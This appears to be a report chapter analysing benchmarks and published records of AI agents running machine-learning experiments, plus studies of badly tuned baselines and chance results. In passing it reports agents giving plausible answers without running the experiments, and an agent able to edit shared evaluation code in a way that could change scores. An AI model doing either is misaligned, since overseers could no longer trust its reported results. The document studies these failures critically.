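*From Reproduction to Replication* (Kim, Wilf and colleagues, 2025) introduces AutoExperiment, a benchmark that tests whether agents can write the code needed to carry out a planned experiment. Kim, Wilf and colleagues took the code of four papers that other researchers had already replicated and identified 85 functions, averaging 26 lines, that the experiments could not run without. The agent receives the paper without its numerical results, the code with one or more of these functions removed, and the commands that run the experiments. It has to write the missing functions, run the commands and report the results. The agent passes only if every result is within 5 per cent of what the original code produces.

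Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best with one function missing, passing 36.5 per cent of the tasks. With two missing it passed 9.6 per cent, and with five missing most models passed almost none. Each attempt had at most 30 minutes, 50 actions and $1 of model use.

The agents benefited from being able to debug. Their first attempt crashed 69 per cent of the time, but many of those runs recovered later. With GPT-4o, an agent free to choose its next action passed 35.3 per cent of the tasks with one function missing, compared with 8.3 per cent for an agent that followed a fixed sequence of steps.

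Repeated attempts helped less. When Kim and colleagues gave GPT-4o five attempts at each task and counted the best, its pass rate rose from 35.3 to 48.2 per cent. If each attempt had an independent 35.3 per cent chance of success on every task, at least one of the five would succeed 89 per cent of the time. The agent evidently kept failing on the same tasks, which limits how much rerunning it can help.

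AutoExperiment is a fairly direct test of faithful execution, but its 5 per cent tolerance is wide for an ablation. In the earlier example, removing QK normalization raised the loss by only 1.4 per cent once each version had its own learning rate, so an agent could get such a component wrong and still pass.

### Completing a whole experiment

*EXP-Bench* (Kon, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tests whether agents can carry out an experiment from design to conclusion. Its 461 tasks come from 51 papers at two leading conferences in 2024. The agent receives a research question, an outline of the method and the paper's code without the scripts for that experiment. It must then decide what to vary and what to hold constant, write the code, run it and answer the question.

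A language model, o3-mini, compares the agent's design, code and conclusion with those of the original research. Separate software runs the agent's code in a clean environment. The table gives scores in per cent for agents using the OpenHands scaffold.

| Model | Design | Code | Code runs | Conclusion | Design, code and conclusion all correct | All correct and code runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
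| o3-mini | 18.4 | 20.3 | 15.0 | 21.0 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 16.0 | 35.0 | 33.2 | 13.4 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 20.6 | 26.2 | 9.3 | 13.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 6.8 | 10.0 | 0.7 | 2.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The best score for each part was between 20 and 35 per cent, but the best agent completed only 0.5 per cent of the experiments, or about two of the 420 tasks for which Kon and colleagues ran its code. The ranking of the top two agents is therefore uncertain, and o3-mini was also grading its own work.

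The most common fault, with a prevalence of 39.7 per cent, was code that lacked an essential component. Some agents, for example, left out techniques the original researchers had used to make their models more robust. OpenHands agents often gave plausible answers without running the experiment, and these attempts could still earn credit for design and code.

Some conclusions lacked the comparison needed to support them. One agent reported that a mathematical transform improved a model that stored its numbers in only four bits, but it gave no ablation showing how the same four-bit model performed without the transform. The agent therefore had no basis for crediting the transform.

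The agents had at most 40 minutes per task, and all the models in the table date from early 2025 or earlier. The 2026 conference version of *EXP-Bench* still reports a 0.5 per cent success rate for complete experiments.

Newer models have done better on a different set of research tasks. *Act As a Real Researcher* (Wang, Lv and colleagues, 2026) includes 82 tasks that a research intern should find straightforward, and gives credit only for completing a task. Claude Opus 4.7 passed 68.3 per cent overall and 57.1 per cent of the hands-on tasks, which include coding and setting up experiments. The tasks differ from those in EXP-Bench, so these results can't replace its scores, but they make it unlikely that current agents would still complete only one experiment in 200.

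### How partial success rates multiply

An experiment is correct only if all its steps are. If four steps succeed independently with probabilities *p*₁ to *p*₄, the chance that all of them succeed is

*P* = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × *p*₃ × *p*₄

With a 25 per cent chance at each step, *P* is 0.4 per cent. The product of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's scores for design, code and conclusion is 0.160 × 0.350 × 0.134, or 0.75 per cent, and it got all three right in 0.7 per cent of tasks. These figures are close partly by luck. The design and code scores are average shares of the criteria met, so the share of tasks with a fully correct design may be lower than the design score. Steps are also rarely independent, since an agent that understands the question is more likely to get both the design and the conclusion right.

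AutoExperiment offers another check. If writing two missing functions were two independent tasks, the pass rate would be about the square of the rate with one function missing.

| Model | One function missing | Square of that rate | Two functions missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 36.5% | 13.3% | 9.6% |
| GPT-4o | 35.3% | 12.5% | 8.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31.8% | 10.1% | 9.6% |
| GPT-4o mini | 27.1% | 7.3% | 2.1% |

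All four models did somewhat worse than the square predicts. A likely reason is that the agent has less surrounding code to learn from when two functions are missing. Kim and colleagues found that GPT-4o could often write a single missing function without seeing the paper, but depended more on the paper as more functions were removed.

Because the success rates of the steps multiply, the completion rate for whole experiments can also rise very quickly. If the chance of success at each of four steps rises from 25 to 85 per cent, the chance of completing the experiment rises from 0.4 to 52 per cent. The low scores of 2025 are therefore a poor guide to how agents perform now. But high reliability is still hard to achieve, because completing a four-step experiment 95 per cent of the time requires a success rate of almost 99 per cent at each step.

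### Finding the best setting without learning the effects

An agent can also run every experiment correctly and still draw the wrong conclusion about a component. *WhatWorkedBench* (Ning, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests for this with tasks that each have four or six on/off options, giving 16 or 64 combinations. The agent can read the code, sees the scores with everything off and everything on, and chooses a limited number of other combinations to measure. It then predicts a score for every combination, and the benchmark uses these predictions to calculate the effect of each option under every combination of the others.

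An option's effect often depends on the other options. In one task, a program searches scientific abstracts, and two of the options change how it counts words. Binary counts record only whether a word appears, and damping reduces the weight of repeated words. Higher scores mean better search results.

| | Ordinary counts | Binary counts |
|---|---|---|
| Damping off | 0.384 | 0.544 |
| Damping on | 0.629 | 0.544 |

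Binary counts raise the score by 0.160 without damping and lower it by about 0.085 with damping. An agent that tested them in only one setting would measure that effect correctly but could easily generalize too far. In 24 of the 36 tasks, at least one option reverses in this way, with both a positive and a negative effect larger than 5 per cent of the full range of scores.

Ning and colleagues also showed that finding the best combination doesn't require knowing these effects. They fitted a simple statistical model to ten of the 16 combinations on each of 22 datasets. The model identified a best combination on 15 datasets, but on 13 of those it got at least one effect wrong by more than 10 per cent of the range.

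Language models can do better by reading the code. In the search task, the code shows that damping can't matter with binary counts, because no word counts more than once. On 12 datasets with four options each, DeepSeek V4 Flash measured up to eight combinations and submitted a full table every time. Ning and colleagues scored the predicted effects from 0, for errors at least as large as the average effect, to 1, for no errors. Flash scored 0.147 higher than a Gaussian process fitted to the same measurements. The Pro version beat the Gaussian process by 0.063 on the 11 tables it submitted, but it failed to submit the twelfth, and counting that as zero removed its lead.

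Each combination has a single fixed score in these tasks, so they don't test whether an agent can tell a real effect from chance.

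## Records of unattended experiment runs

Benchmark tasks usually last minutes or hours, and their designers already know a good answer. In a real campaign, agents may work for days on an unsolved problem, and one early mistake can spoil thousands of later runs. In the records published in 2026, agents found better settings and repaired crashes without help, but silent bugs persisted until people found them, in one case after thousands of experiments.

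### Karpathy's autoresearch

*autoresearch* (Karpathy, 2026) gives an agent a small but complete program for training a language model on one GPU. Three files matter. The first prepares the data and calculates val_bpb, and the agent may not change it. The second contains the model, the training algorithm and the hyperparameters, and the agent edits it. The third contains instructions in ordinary English, which a person edits.

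The agent keeps an edit only if val_bpb improves. Each run trains for five minutes, not counting start-up time, so the agent can run about 12 experiments an hour, or 100 overnight. The fixed time makes runs comparable even when the agent changes the size of the model, because a larger model is kept only if it improves val_bpb despite its slower steps. However, a change that helps in the first five minutes may hurt in a longer run. Successive halving carries the same risk because it drops settings early.

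Fortune (2026) reported in March that Karpathy had let an agent run for two days. It carried out 700 experiments and found 20 changes that improved training, about 3 per cent of its attempts. Together, the 20 changes cut the training time of a larger model by 11 per cent. The agent used a private version of autoresearch, and its pace of almost 15 experiments an hour suggests that this version had more hardware or shorter runs than the public one.

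Karpathy's *nanochat* (2025), an open-source system for training small chat models, has a public contest to reduce the "time to GPT-2". This is the time that eight H100 GPUs need to train a model that beats GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, on CORE, a score combining 22 language tests. According to nanochat's *Leaderboard*, the agent made its changes on a 12-layer model. On a 24-layer model, the same changes lowered the record from 2.02 to 1.80 hours, a reduction of 11 per cent.

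Karpathy confirmed the record with five identical runs, which averaged 0.2690 on CORE against a threshold of 0.2565. One run would not have been enough, because seven runs of the previous record's setup ranged from 0.2512 to 0.2677 and three missed the threshold. If the new runs varied as much as the old ones, the two averages differ by almost four standard errors, so the changes very probably helped as a group. The five runs provide little evidence about each change separately, and some of the 20 changes may have survived because of one lucky five-minute run.

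The agent did the search, and Karpathy checked the result at a larger scale. He also decided how much of the improvement to use to shorten the training run. He reduced the training data per parameter by about 8 per cent and stopped there because the validation loss was by then only just below the previous record's (0.71808 compared with 0.71854).

Findings on a small model do not always carry over to larger ones. Earlier in the contest, a batch size tuned on the 12-layer model was too small for a 26-layer one, and Karpathy had to double it. The largest recent improvement also came from people, who switched to another training dataset. The switch accounted for most of a fall from 2.76 to 2.02 hours, which in percentage terms was more than twice the agent's reduction. In the public version of autoresearch, agents may not edit the file that prepares the data, so they could not have found that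 improvement.

Newer campaigns require repeated runs. Prime Intellect, an AI company, instructed agents to improve a small language model's training algorithm autonomously, without ever asking for input. The goal was to bring the average validation loss below 3.28 in as few training steps as possible, and a record counted only if it met a standard of statistical significance. This rule makes it harder for an agent to build on a lucky run, but it doesn't guard against a scorer that is wrong in every run.

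### 10,469 experiments on dashcam videos

Li's dashcam campaign is the largest of these records. Its two agents, Claude Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro, worked through the same cycle for 27 days:

1. The agent reads the 20 best results, a summary of what it and the other agent have tried recently, and the last ten failures.
2. It proposes three to five configurations, each with a reason.
3. Software expands the promising ones into small sweeps, for instance over several learning rates.
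4. The software removes near-duplicates and puts the rest in a queue for 16 GPUs.
5. Each finished run adds its score to the shared results.

The cycle produced 42,042 candidate configurations, and the system ran a quarter of them. Training used 3,227 GPU-hours, and the language models cost about $2,000. Most runs were short because they trained only a small network on stored features (lists of numbers) that a larger, already trained network had extracted from the video frames.

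The choice of that larger network mattered most. For the first ten days, the agents used networks trained on still images. On 17 February, one agent proposed V-JEPA 2, which was trained on video, and by the end all of the 100 best models used it. The agents also combined features from three networks, which was not part of the initial design. They built more than 50 models this way, and the best came tenth overall.

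Li counts 7.6 per cent of the experiments as automatic sweeps, but they make up 13 per cent of the top 100. This is partly because the software only ran sweeps around configurations that already looked good.

### The four bugs in order

Li measured each model by its average precision, which is 1 if the model ranks every collision video above every ordinary one and about 0.5 if it ranks them at random. Between 25 and 27 February, roughly two-thirds of the way through the campaign, people fixed four faults in the code:

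| Fixed on | Fault | Best score after the fix |
|---|---|---|
| (before any fix) | | 0.8478 |
| 25 February | Evaluation used the wrong division of the data | Not reported |
| 26 February | The code ignored the choice of loss | 0.8851 |
| 27 February | The code always averaged over frames | 0.8962 |
| 27 February | Evaluation processed the videos differently from training | 0.9245 |

The first fault affected 8,730 experiments. The evaluation code loaded the wrong list of which videos belonged to each data split, so it scored models on a contaminated test set. Contamination normally inflates scores, but the best score rose after the fix, and Li does not explain why.

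The second fault disabled a whole branch of the search. The agents could choose focal loss, which gives less weight to examples that the model already gets right. If the model assigns probability *p* to the correct answer, focal loss multiplies the usual loss by (1 − *p*)^*γ*, apart from a constant. With *γ* = 3, an easy example with *p* = 0.9 keeps a thousandth of its weight, and an uncertain one with *p* = 0.5 keeps an eighth. Because the code ignored this choice, a sweep over *γ* would have shown no effect at all. In Li's final results, the best model with focal loss scored 0.9245 and the best with the ordinary loss scored 0.8763. (The comparison is rough, because it takes the best of two groups that may differ in size and in their other settings.)

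The third fault, the pooling bug, ruled out attention pooling, which learns which frames to emphasize. Averaging weights every frame equally, so if a collision is visible in two frames of a 20-frame clip, those two get a tenth of the total weight.

The fourth fault was a mismatch in padding, the filler that brings clips to the same length. After people fixed it, the best score rose by 0.028, the largest rise that Li reports for a single fix. A list of scores does not show whether the fault had lowered all of them equally or had also changed their ranking.

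The search continued between fixes, so the agents may have contributed to these increases. Li's own analysis suggests that the repairs did most of the work. It fits the best score after *N* experiments to the curve

best score = *a* − *b* · *N*^(−*c*)

where *a* is the score that the search approaches in the long run. A larger *c* means faster progress. Over the full campaign *c* was 0.34, so doubling the number of experiments would have removed 21 per cent of the remaining gap. For the experiments after the last fix it was 0.11, or 7 per cent per doubling. Li concludes that bug fixes drove most of the apparent convergence, although the curve fits the full campaign poorly. Someone who saw only a rising best score would have given the agents credit for the repairs.

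### Why the agents repaired crashes but missed the bugs

The repair system fixed 52 of 64 crashes at the first attempt, but it started only when a run failed. The four bugs produced no error record, so they did not trigger a repair. The agents wrote configurations and read scores, and Li writes that they "cannot verify the code execution layer".

A first-attempt success also means only that the repaired run finished. A common repair was to reduce the batch size when a run exceeded the GPU's memory, but batch size was one of the hyperparameters in the search. If a repair lowers the planned batch size from 128 to 64 and the software doesn't update the record, the results will list the score under 128, an error that is harder to notice than the original crash.

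The number of experiments affected by the bugs is uncertain. Li attributes about 8,975 affected experiments to three of the bugs and separately counts 3,003 experiments after the last fix. Together these exceed the campaign's total by 1,509, so some experiments must fall into both groups or the counts must use different definitions. If all 3,003 were clean, at most 7,466 experiments could have been affected, or 71 per cent of the total, compared with 86 per cent if the figure of 8,975 is right.

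Incomplete records limited what anyone could learn afterwards. Only 1,337 of the 10,469 experiments had configuration records that software could fully read, because the format had changed partway through. Changes to the logging also left no reliable record of which agent had proposed 78 per cent of the experiments. This may not matter much in a search for one good model, but the result of a sweep is the table of settings and scores, so a sweep that loses seven-eighths of that table has mostly failed.

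One of Li's main conclusions also depends on which experiments were included. The choice of architecture explains 94 per cent of the variation in scores after the fixes, and Li takes this as evidence that the agents did more than tune hyperparameters. But some architectures had far more experiments than others, and when Li took ten from each, the share fell to 50 per cent. Among models that used V-JEPA 2 features, the choice of network for combining information over time explained only 3.5 per cent. Most of the effect therefore comes from one good choice of features.

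### The comparison with random search

Li also asked whether the agents had searched better than random search would have. All figures for the agents in this comparison come from the 3,003 experiments after the last fix:

| Method | Best score after 50 runs | After 100 | After 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents, in their actual order | 0.9852 | 0.9852 | 0.9901 |
| The agents' configurations in random order | 0.9876 | 0.9897 | 0.9944 |
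| TPE, choosing among the agents' configurations | 0.9874 | 0.9910 | 0.9949 |
| New random configurations | 0.9648 | 0.9751 | Not run |

Random order and TPE both appear to beat the agents, but they could only pick configurations that the agents had already designed, including those from the end of the campaign. Fifty random picks from that pool draw on everything the agents had learned by then. The result suggests that good configurations were so common by this stage that it hardly mattered which ones ran first. Li acknowledges that it does not show random search to be the better method.

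The last row avoids that problem, because Li drew 172 new configurations from the full search space and trained them separately. The agents lead by 0.020 after 50 runs and by 0.010 after 100. Here the confounding favours the agents, because their runs are counted from the last fix, when they had already run more than 7,000 experiments and had discovered V-JEPA 2 ten days earlier. Random search started with no results and picked V-JEPA 2 about one time in six, so only about eight of its first 50 models used the features that worked.

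Two other comparisons would have been more informative. Running random search with V-JEPA 2 in every run would have tested whether the agents chose the remaining settings well. Restarting the agents from scratch with the corrected code would have tested whether they discover good features sooner. The validation set had only 177 videos, so a few videos changing places in a ranking could also produce a difference of 0.02. Li's data are compatible with a real advantage for the agents but do not establish one.

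On a second set of collision videos, a different network gave the best features. Li presents this as confirmation that agents discover an architecture suited to the task. However, the 31 runs in that test used random configurations, so they show that the best architecture varies between datasets but don't measure the agents' ability to find it.

### Two best scores that do not agree

Li reports that the campaign's best model scored 0.9245 on the validation data, but in the comparison above, the agents had reached 0.9852 after 50 runs and 0.9901 after 500. A running best cannot exceed the best score of the whole campaign, so the two sets of figures must come from different measurements.

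Li uses the same name for both measures and reports both in the results summary without reconciling them. The two sets of figures may come from different parts of the data or different versions of the evaluation code, or one set may be wrong. They differ by 0.061, three times the agents' claimed lead over random search. Taken literally, random search's 0.9648 would also beat the best model the agents found in 27 days.

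This weakens the evidence about search more than the evidence about bugs, because the claim that agents outperformed random search depends on the exact scores. A setting that the code ignores is a fault whatever the model scores, so the account of the four faults does not rely on those numbers.

### AlphaLab's three tiers of failure

*ALPHALAB* (Hogan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent system built at the bank Morgan Stanley. The system explores a dataset, writes its own evaluation code, and then runs up to 50 experiments. One agent proposes experiments and others write the code, run it and report on the results. A shared file of lessons, the playbook, carries findings from one experiment to the next. Campaigns took 12 to 48 hours on four GPUs and cost $150 to $200 in model use.

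Hogan and colleagues compared AlphaLab with a keep-or-revert loop in the style of autoresearch. The loop used GPT-5.2 and made 50 attempts at training a small language model, keeping three changes and reaching a val_bpb of 1.020. AlphaLab reached 0.970 with the same model, though scores varied by about as much between repeated campaigns. On a traffic-forecasting task, the loop did slightly worse than a single answer from the same model without any search. Hogan and colleagues think the loop got stuck near a poor starting point.

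They sort AlphaLab's failures into three tiers:

| Tier | Example | Usual remedy |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Programming errors | A run exceeds the GPU's memory | Agents repair the code |
| 2. Evaluation errors | A score comes from the wrong test | Manual review |
| 3. Strategic failures | The search fixes on one idea too early | A person redirects it |

Agents handled most of the first tier themselves. They could try twice to repair a failed experiment, and if more than 40 per cent of recent experiments failed, a supervising agent looked for a common cause. In one campaign, 45 per cent of experiments were failing because the agents had misunderstood how the evaluation code passed its inputs. The supervisor added a note on this to the shared instructions, and the failure rate fell below 10 per cent within three experiments.

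Hogan and colleagues report that 38 per cent of GPT-5.2's language-model experiments produced no valid score, against 3 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6, but the two rates treat cancelled experiments differently. GPT-5.2's rate (17 out of 45) includes 12 cancelled experiments, while Opus's (1 out of 37) leaves out its 14. Without cancellations, GPT-5.2's rate falls to 15 per cent (5 out of 33), which is still higher than Opus's.

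A repair could also damage the whole campaign. Late in the GPT-5.2 campaign, an agent fixing one experiment introduced an indentation error into the evaluation program that all the experiments shared, and later experiments failed as soon as they started. The supervisor found the faulty line, but by then the budget had run out. The crashes made this error obvious, but an agent with permission to edit the shared evaluation code could as easily have changed how it calculated the score, and every run would have finished normally.

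The second tier, which Hogan and colleagues call silent corruption, is the most dangerous because the supervisor responds only to failed experiments. When forecasting electricity use, GPT-5.2 produced some suspiciously low errors, probably because information about the answers had leaked into the inputs. The system flagged these results in its progress reports but did not remove them from the rankings. AlphaLab has a separate agent that critiques the evaluation code before any experiment begins, but it did not catch the problem.

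A weaker model failed at this tier completely. GPT-5.1-mini ran 33 language-model experiments without ever calculating val_bpb correctly. The calculation converts the loss per token, a token being a short piece of text, into bits per byte:

val_bpb = loss per token × 1.443 / bytes per token

A loss of 3.0 nats per token, at four bytes per token, equals 1.08 bits per byte. Without the division by bytes per token, the result would be 4.33. The agent's scores ranged from zero to infinity. By the time it described the problem in its playbook, it had used up its budget.

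### Smoke-test scores on the leaderboard

Before a full run, AlphaLab's agents do a smoke test, a quick trial on very little data that only checks whether the code works. In two campaigns with GPT-5.2, scores from smoke tests ended up on the leaderboard next to scores from full runs.

In the language-model campaign, the smoke tests gave a val_bpb of about 8.0 and the full runs gave 0.98 to 1.21. A model that guesses evenly among the 256 possible bytes scores exactly 8 bits per byte, so a model that scores about 8.0 has learned almost nothing. The agent that planned the experiments noticed that smoke-test and full-run results were mixed together and warned in the playbook that this could reverse the rankings. For example, a promising model would come last if the leaderboard showed only its smoke test.

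The traffic campaign was harder to check. A full evaluation covered 6,034 forecasts, seven for each of 862 road sensors, but some leaderboard scores came from only ten. Ten forecasts for quiet roads can have a low error that makes a model look good. The agents' playbook eventually included an instruction to confirm that every evaluation had 6,034 forecasts. That one-line test doesn't require judging which scores look plausible, and similar tests could be written for most of the bugs in Li's campaign.

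Hogan and colleagues report two different best errors for GPT-5.2 in their traffic results. Their main table lists 0.0220, behind Opus, which has the lowest error at 0.0214. Elsewhere they credit GPT-5.2 with 0.0184 from a full evaluation, which would make it the clear winner. They do not explain the difference, and as with Li's two best scores, the ranking depends on which figure is right.

The agents sometimes judged their own results well. In a campaign on exchange rates, the top two trading models had Sharpe ratios (average return divided by its variability) of 4.2 and 2.8, while the third had 0.7. In their reports, the agents called the top two unreliable because each ratio was based on only five trades per currency. An automatic keep-or-discard rule would have kept the top model as the basis for further work.

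### How often a person should check

Strategic failures cause no errors in the code or the scores. On the traffic task, Opus settled on one type of model after about ten experiments and used the remaining 40 to try variations of it. In 14 of these, Opus tried to correct the model's forecasts afterwards, but none gave a meaningful improvement. It never tried iTransformer, which had worked best for GPT-5.2.

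Hogan and colleagues estimate that about one campaign in five would benefit from a person redirecting the search. In their experience, a short check every 15 to 20 experiments is enough to catch strategic failures. They did not test this schedule, because they allowed no human intervention in their reported campaigns so that the comparisons would be fair.

The schedule requires two or three checks for a campaign of 50 experiments. Karpathy's 700 experiments in two days would have needed a check roughly every hour, day and night, and Li's campaign would have needed about 20 to 25 checks a day for 27 days. At that scale, a person would have to check at set times instead of after a set number of experiments, or look only at results that software had flagged.

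The advice also covers only the third tier. Someone who glances at the leaderboard can see that 20 experiments in a row used the same type of model, but would not have seen that Li's code ignored the choice of loss, because the configurations looked varied and the scores normal.

### OpenAI's figures on its own agents

AI companies run far more experiments than any of these campaigns, but outsiders see only summaries. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, examines how much the company's researchers use agents, what the agents cost compared with human labour, and how the number of experiments has changed. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, gives the main success rates:

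| Task | Agents' success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Research tasks of two to four hours | 46% |
| Complex code for running trained models | 25% |

Monitoring is the closest of the three to the routine work of a sweep, and agents do it much better than they write difficult code. At a success rate of 79 per cent, they still fail about one monitoring task in five. The rate also doesn't show which problems they caught. A stalled job or a sudden rise in the loss appears in the training log, but a run that ignores its loss setting produces a log that looks normal. An agent could catch every warning sign in the logs of Li's 8,975 affected experiments and still leave the bugs in place.

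These rates are for work inside OpenAI, where researchers decide what to give the agents, and a single percentage doesn't show how those decisions affect it. The rate will be higher than for research tasks in general if researchers delegate mainly what they expect an agent to manage. It may also stay level while the agents improve, if researchers give better models harder tasks.

In an earlier OpenAI report, more than half of the successful tasks that took agents four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention, Fortune (2026) reported in September. Those tasks count as successes for agents working with a person, but they are not evidence that the agents could have worked unattended.

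The Rundown AI pointed out that the September success charts also left out tasks with an uncertain outcome. Suppose that 40 of 100 tasks succeed, 20 fail and 40 are uncertain. Leaving out the uncertain ones gives a success rate of 67 per cent, though the true rate could be anywhere from 40 to 80 per cent. Undiscovered bugs make this worse, because a run with one may not be counted as uncertain. On 24 February, the day before the first fix, almost all of Li's completed experiments would have looked like successes.

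OpenAI's count of experiments per active experimenter was higher in August than in any month since the company began counting in January 2025. The increase cannot be credited to agents alone, because the available computing power also grew and there was no comparison group without agents. The count also doesn't measure how many experiments ran as specified. Li's campaign, for example, ran the most experiments while its evaluation code was using the wrong data.

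## Badly tuned baselines and random variation

An experiment with no bugs can still lead to a false conclusion. A new method may beat its baseline only because researchers tuned it more, or because one run happened to score well. People made both mistakes long before agents did, and the clearest evidence comes from studies that retuned published methods under equal conditions.

### Retuned language models and image generators

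By 2017, researchers had published several network designs that seemed to predict text better than the LSTM, a design from 1997. Melis, Dyer and Blunsom (2017), in *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models*, retuned the LSTM and two of its rivals with the same automatic tuner and the same limits on model size. The table gives perplexity, a measure of prediction error where lower is better, on one collection of text.

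| Design | Earlier published score | After retuning |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 69.0 | 58.3 |
| Recurrent highway network | 65.4 | 62.2 |
| NAS (found by automated search) | 64.0 | 59.7 |

After retuning, the LSTM went from last to first. Retuning helped it much more than it helped the recurrent highway network, probably because that network's inventors had already tuned it well. Melis and colleagues consider this imbalance nearly unavoidable, since people try many settings while they develop a new method. They could not rule out that their own setup favoured the LSTM.

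Reusing hyperparameters tuned for another dataset can make a baseline look weaker than it is. On one text dataset, an LSTM with hyperparameters tuned for a different dataset had a perplexity of 76.3, worse than both competing models (69.8 and 75.6). With hyperparameters tuned for the new dataset, its perplexity was 65.9, better than both.

In *Are GANs Created Equal?*, Lucic, Kurach and colleagues (2017) did the same for generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one network learns to produce images by competing against a second that tries to spot fakes. They tested seven kinds of GAN and one other image generator on four datasets. They tried 100 random settings for each model on each dataset, then reran the best setting 50 times with new seeds, for a total of 3,200 search runs and 1,600 reruns. Repeating the study would take one GPU almost seven years.

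None of the seven GANs was best on every dataset. WGAN GP produced the best faces by a wide margin but the worst handwritten digits. With enough tuning, most reached similar scores, and a weaker method with a large tuning budget could beat a better one with a small budget. Lucic and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the range of results a method achieves at a given budget instead of its best score.

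They also found no evidence that any newer GAN consistently beat one of the original versions from 2014. But in their own results, a variant called WGAN had a better average than that original on all four datasets, although its lead on the digits dataset was tiny. Each method had only one search of 100 random settings per dataset, and another 100 could have produced a different winner. The 50 reruns don't measure this variation, only how much one setting varies with the seed.

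### Speedups that shrink when the baseline improves

The same problem has affected recent work on training language models. AdamW has long been the standard training algorithm, and the inventors of many alternatives have reported speedups of 1.4 to 2 times over it. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) compares AdamW with ten alternatives on models of 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters. It defines speedup as the amount of training data AdamW needs to reach a given loss, divided by the amount the alternative needs.

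They tuned the algorithms in three phases:

1. For six combinations of model size and amount of data, they changed one hyperparameter at a time and tried a whole grid of values. They kept a new value only if it lowered the validation loss by more than 0.003, and went on until no change helped.
2. They identified the hyperparameters whose best values shift with the size of the model or the amount of data, and retuned only those for six more combinations.
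3. They fitted a formula to the best values and used it to predict good settings for the largest model. A full sweep of AdamW at that size found nothing more than 0.003 better than the prediction.

Many earlier studies used the AdamW settings from the published recipe for GPT-3. Changing only the learning rate in that recipe made AdamW up to twice as fast on a small model. An alternative optimizer that appeared twice as fast as untuned AdamW might therefore have been no faster than well-tuned AdamW.

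Wen and colleagues found that no alternative optimizer was more than 1.4 times as fast as tuned AdamW, and the best ones' speedup fell to about 1.1 times at 1.2 billion parameters. The inventors of Soap, one of the alternatives, had tuned AdamW separately, and their reported speedup of 1.4 times was the closest to what Wen and colleagues measured.

A fair comparison requires tuning each algorithm separately. AdamW works best with a weight decay of about 0.1, while a similar algorithm called Lion needs about 0.6, so any shared value puts at least one of them at a disadvantage. Stopping runs early can also produce the wrong ranking, because the loss curves of two algorithms may cross more than once as the learning rate falls towards the end of training.

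A baseline can be weak even after careful tuning. The inventors of Sophia, another alternative optimizer, tuned AdamW's learning rate, but their code did not fully shuffle the training data. This made AdamW's best learning rate much lower than it would have been with proper shuffling. In Wen and colleagues' tests, Sophia gave no significant speedup for models under half a billion parameters.

Even when baselines are tuned equally, studies can rank algorithms differently. Another team's study from about the same time also tuned its baselines, but it ranked Muon below two algorithms that Wen and colleagues either would place below Muon or did not test. Wen and colleagues attribute the disagreement mainly to the other team's smaller batches, so each ranking may be right for the conditions of its study.

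### How the search space can decide the winner

Even when two methods get the same number of tuning runs, the comparison can be unfair because of which hyperparameters are tuned. Cooper, Lu and colleagues (2021) showed in *Hyperparameter Optimization Is Deceiving Us, and How to Stop It* that this choice can reverse a conclusion. They first repeated a well-known experiment on an image-recognition network that compared Adam, the predecessor of AdamW, with two simpler training algorithms, SGD and heavy ball. The simpler algorithms performed better when only the learning rate was tuned and Adam's other settings were left at their defaults.

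Cooper and colleagues then tuned Adam's hyperparameter *ε* as well, and the gap disappeared. Adam divides each parameter's step by a running measure of its recent gradients (the slopes that guide training) plus *ε*. The default *ε* is tiny and only prevents division by zero. When *ε* is very large, Adam divides every step by almost the same number and behaves much like heavy ball. A tie is therefore unsurprising, because the wider search space included settings that make Adam nearly the same as heavy ball.

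More seeds would not have exposed the problem, because they measure variation within a single search space. Here the conclusion depended on the choice of search space, and a result can be statistically significant in one space but not in another.

To define a trustworthy conclusion, Cooper and colleagues imagine a demon that wants to deceive a researcher. It can run searches with any permitted search space and any seed, and delete the records it dislikes, but it has only a limited time *t*. Let *p* be a statement such as "SGD beats Adam". A procedure is safe if the demon cannot choose between making the researcher conclude *p* and making the researcher conclude not-*p*:

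not (◇ₜ *Bp* and ◇ₜ *B*¬*p*)

Here *Bp* means "the researcher concludes *p*", and ◇ₜ means "the demon can bring this about within time *t*".

A sceptical researcher can meet this condition by accepting *p* only if the results support it and the demon could not have produced support for not-*p* in time *t*. Under this rule, the demon cannot choose whether the researcher accepts *p* or not-*p*. To get not-*p* accepted, the demon would have to be able to produce support for it in that time, and if it could do that, the researcher would not accept *p*.

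Nobody can check everything a demon might do, so Cooper and colleagues also give a practical version for random search. The researcher runs *K* × *R* random settings, divides them into *R* groups of *K*, and accepts a conclusion only if every group supports it. The proof requires

*R* ≥ √(*t* · *e*^(*γK*) / *K*)

where *γ* limits how much two permitted search spaces may differ. Suppose the demon can afford 1,000 runs and each group has ten. If no setting is more than about 1.1 times as likely under one search space as under another (*γ* = 0.1), 17 groups are enough, or 170 runs. If the ratio can reach 2.7 (*γ* = 1), the researcher needs almost 15,000 runs. The guarantee is affordable only when people already nearly agree on the search space, and in the Adam experiment that was the point in dispute.

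Cooper and colleagues tested a looser version of the defence, without the full guarantee. They trained 200 models with each algorithm, drew 10,000 small samples from them and recorded the majority result in each. About 79 per cent of the samples contradicted the statement that SGD beats Adam. A researcher who requires 75 per cent agreement would reject the statement, and one who requires 80 per cent would reach no conclusion. The defence works largely by avoiding a conclusion when the evidence is weak, which is sensible but does not help a researcher who has to choose an algorithm.

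### The best of 100 useless changes

Chance can produce a false improvement even with a fixed search space and a well-tuned baseline. Suppose an agent tests 100 changes once each, and none has any effect. The scores differ only by chance, with a standard deviation (typical spread) of *σ*. On average, the best of the 100 will look about 2.5*σ* better than the baseline, and there is a 90 per cent chance that at least one will look more than 2*σ* better.

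| Changes with no effect | Average lead of the best one |
|---|---|
| 4 | 1.03*σ* |
| 16 | 1.77*σ* |
| 100 | 2.51*σ* |
| 1,000 | 3.24*σ* |

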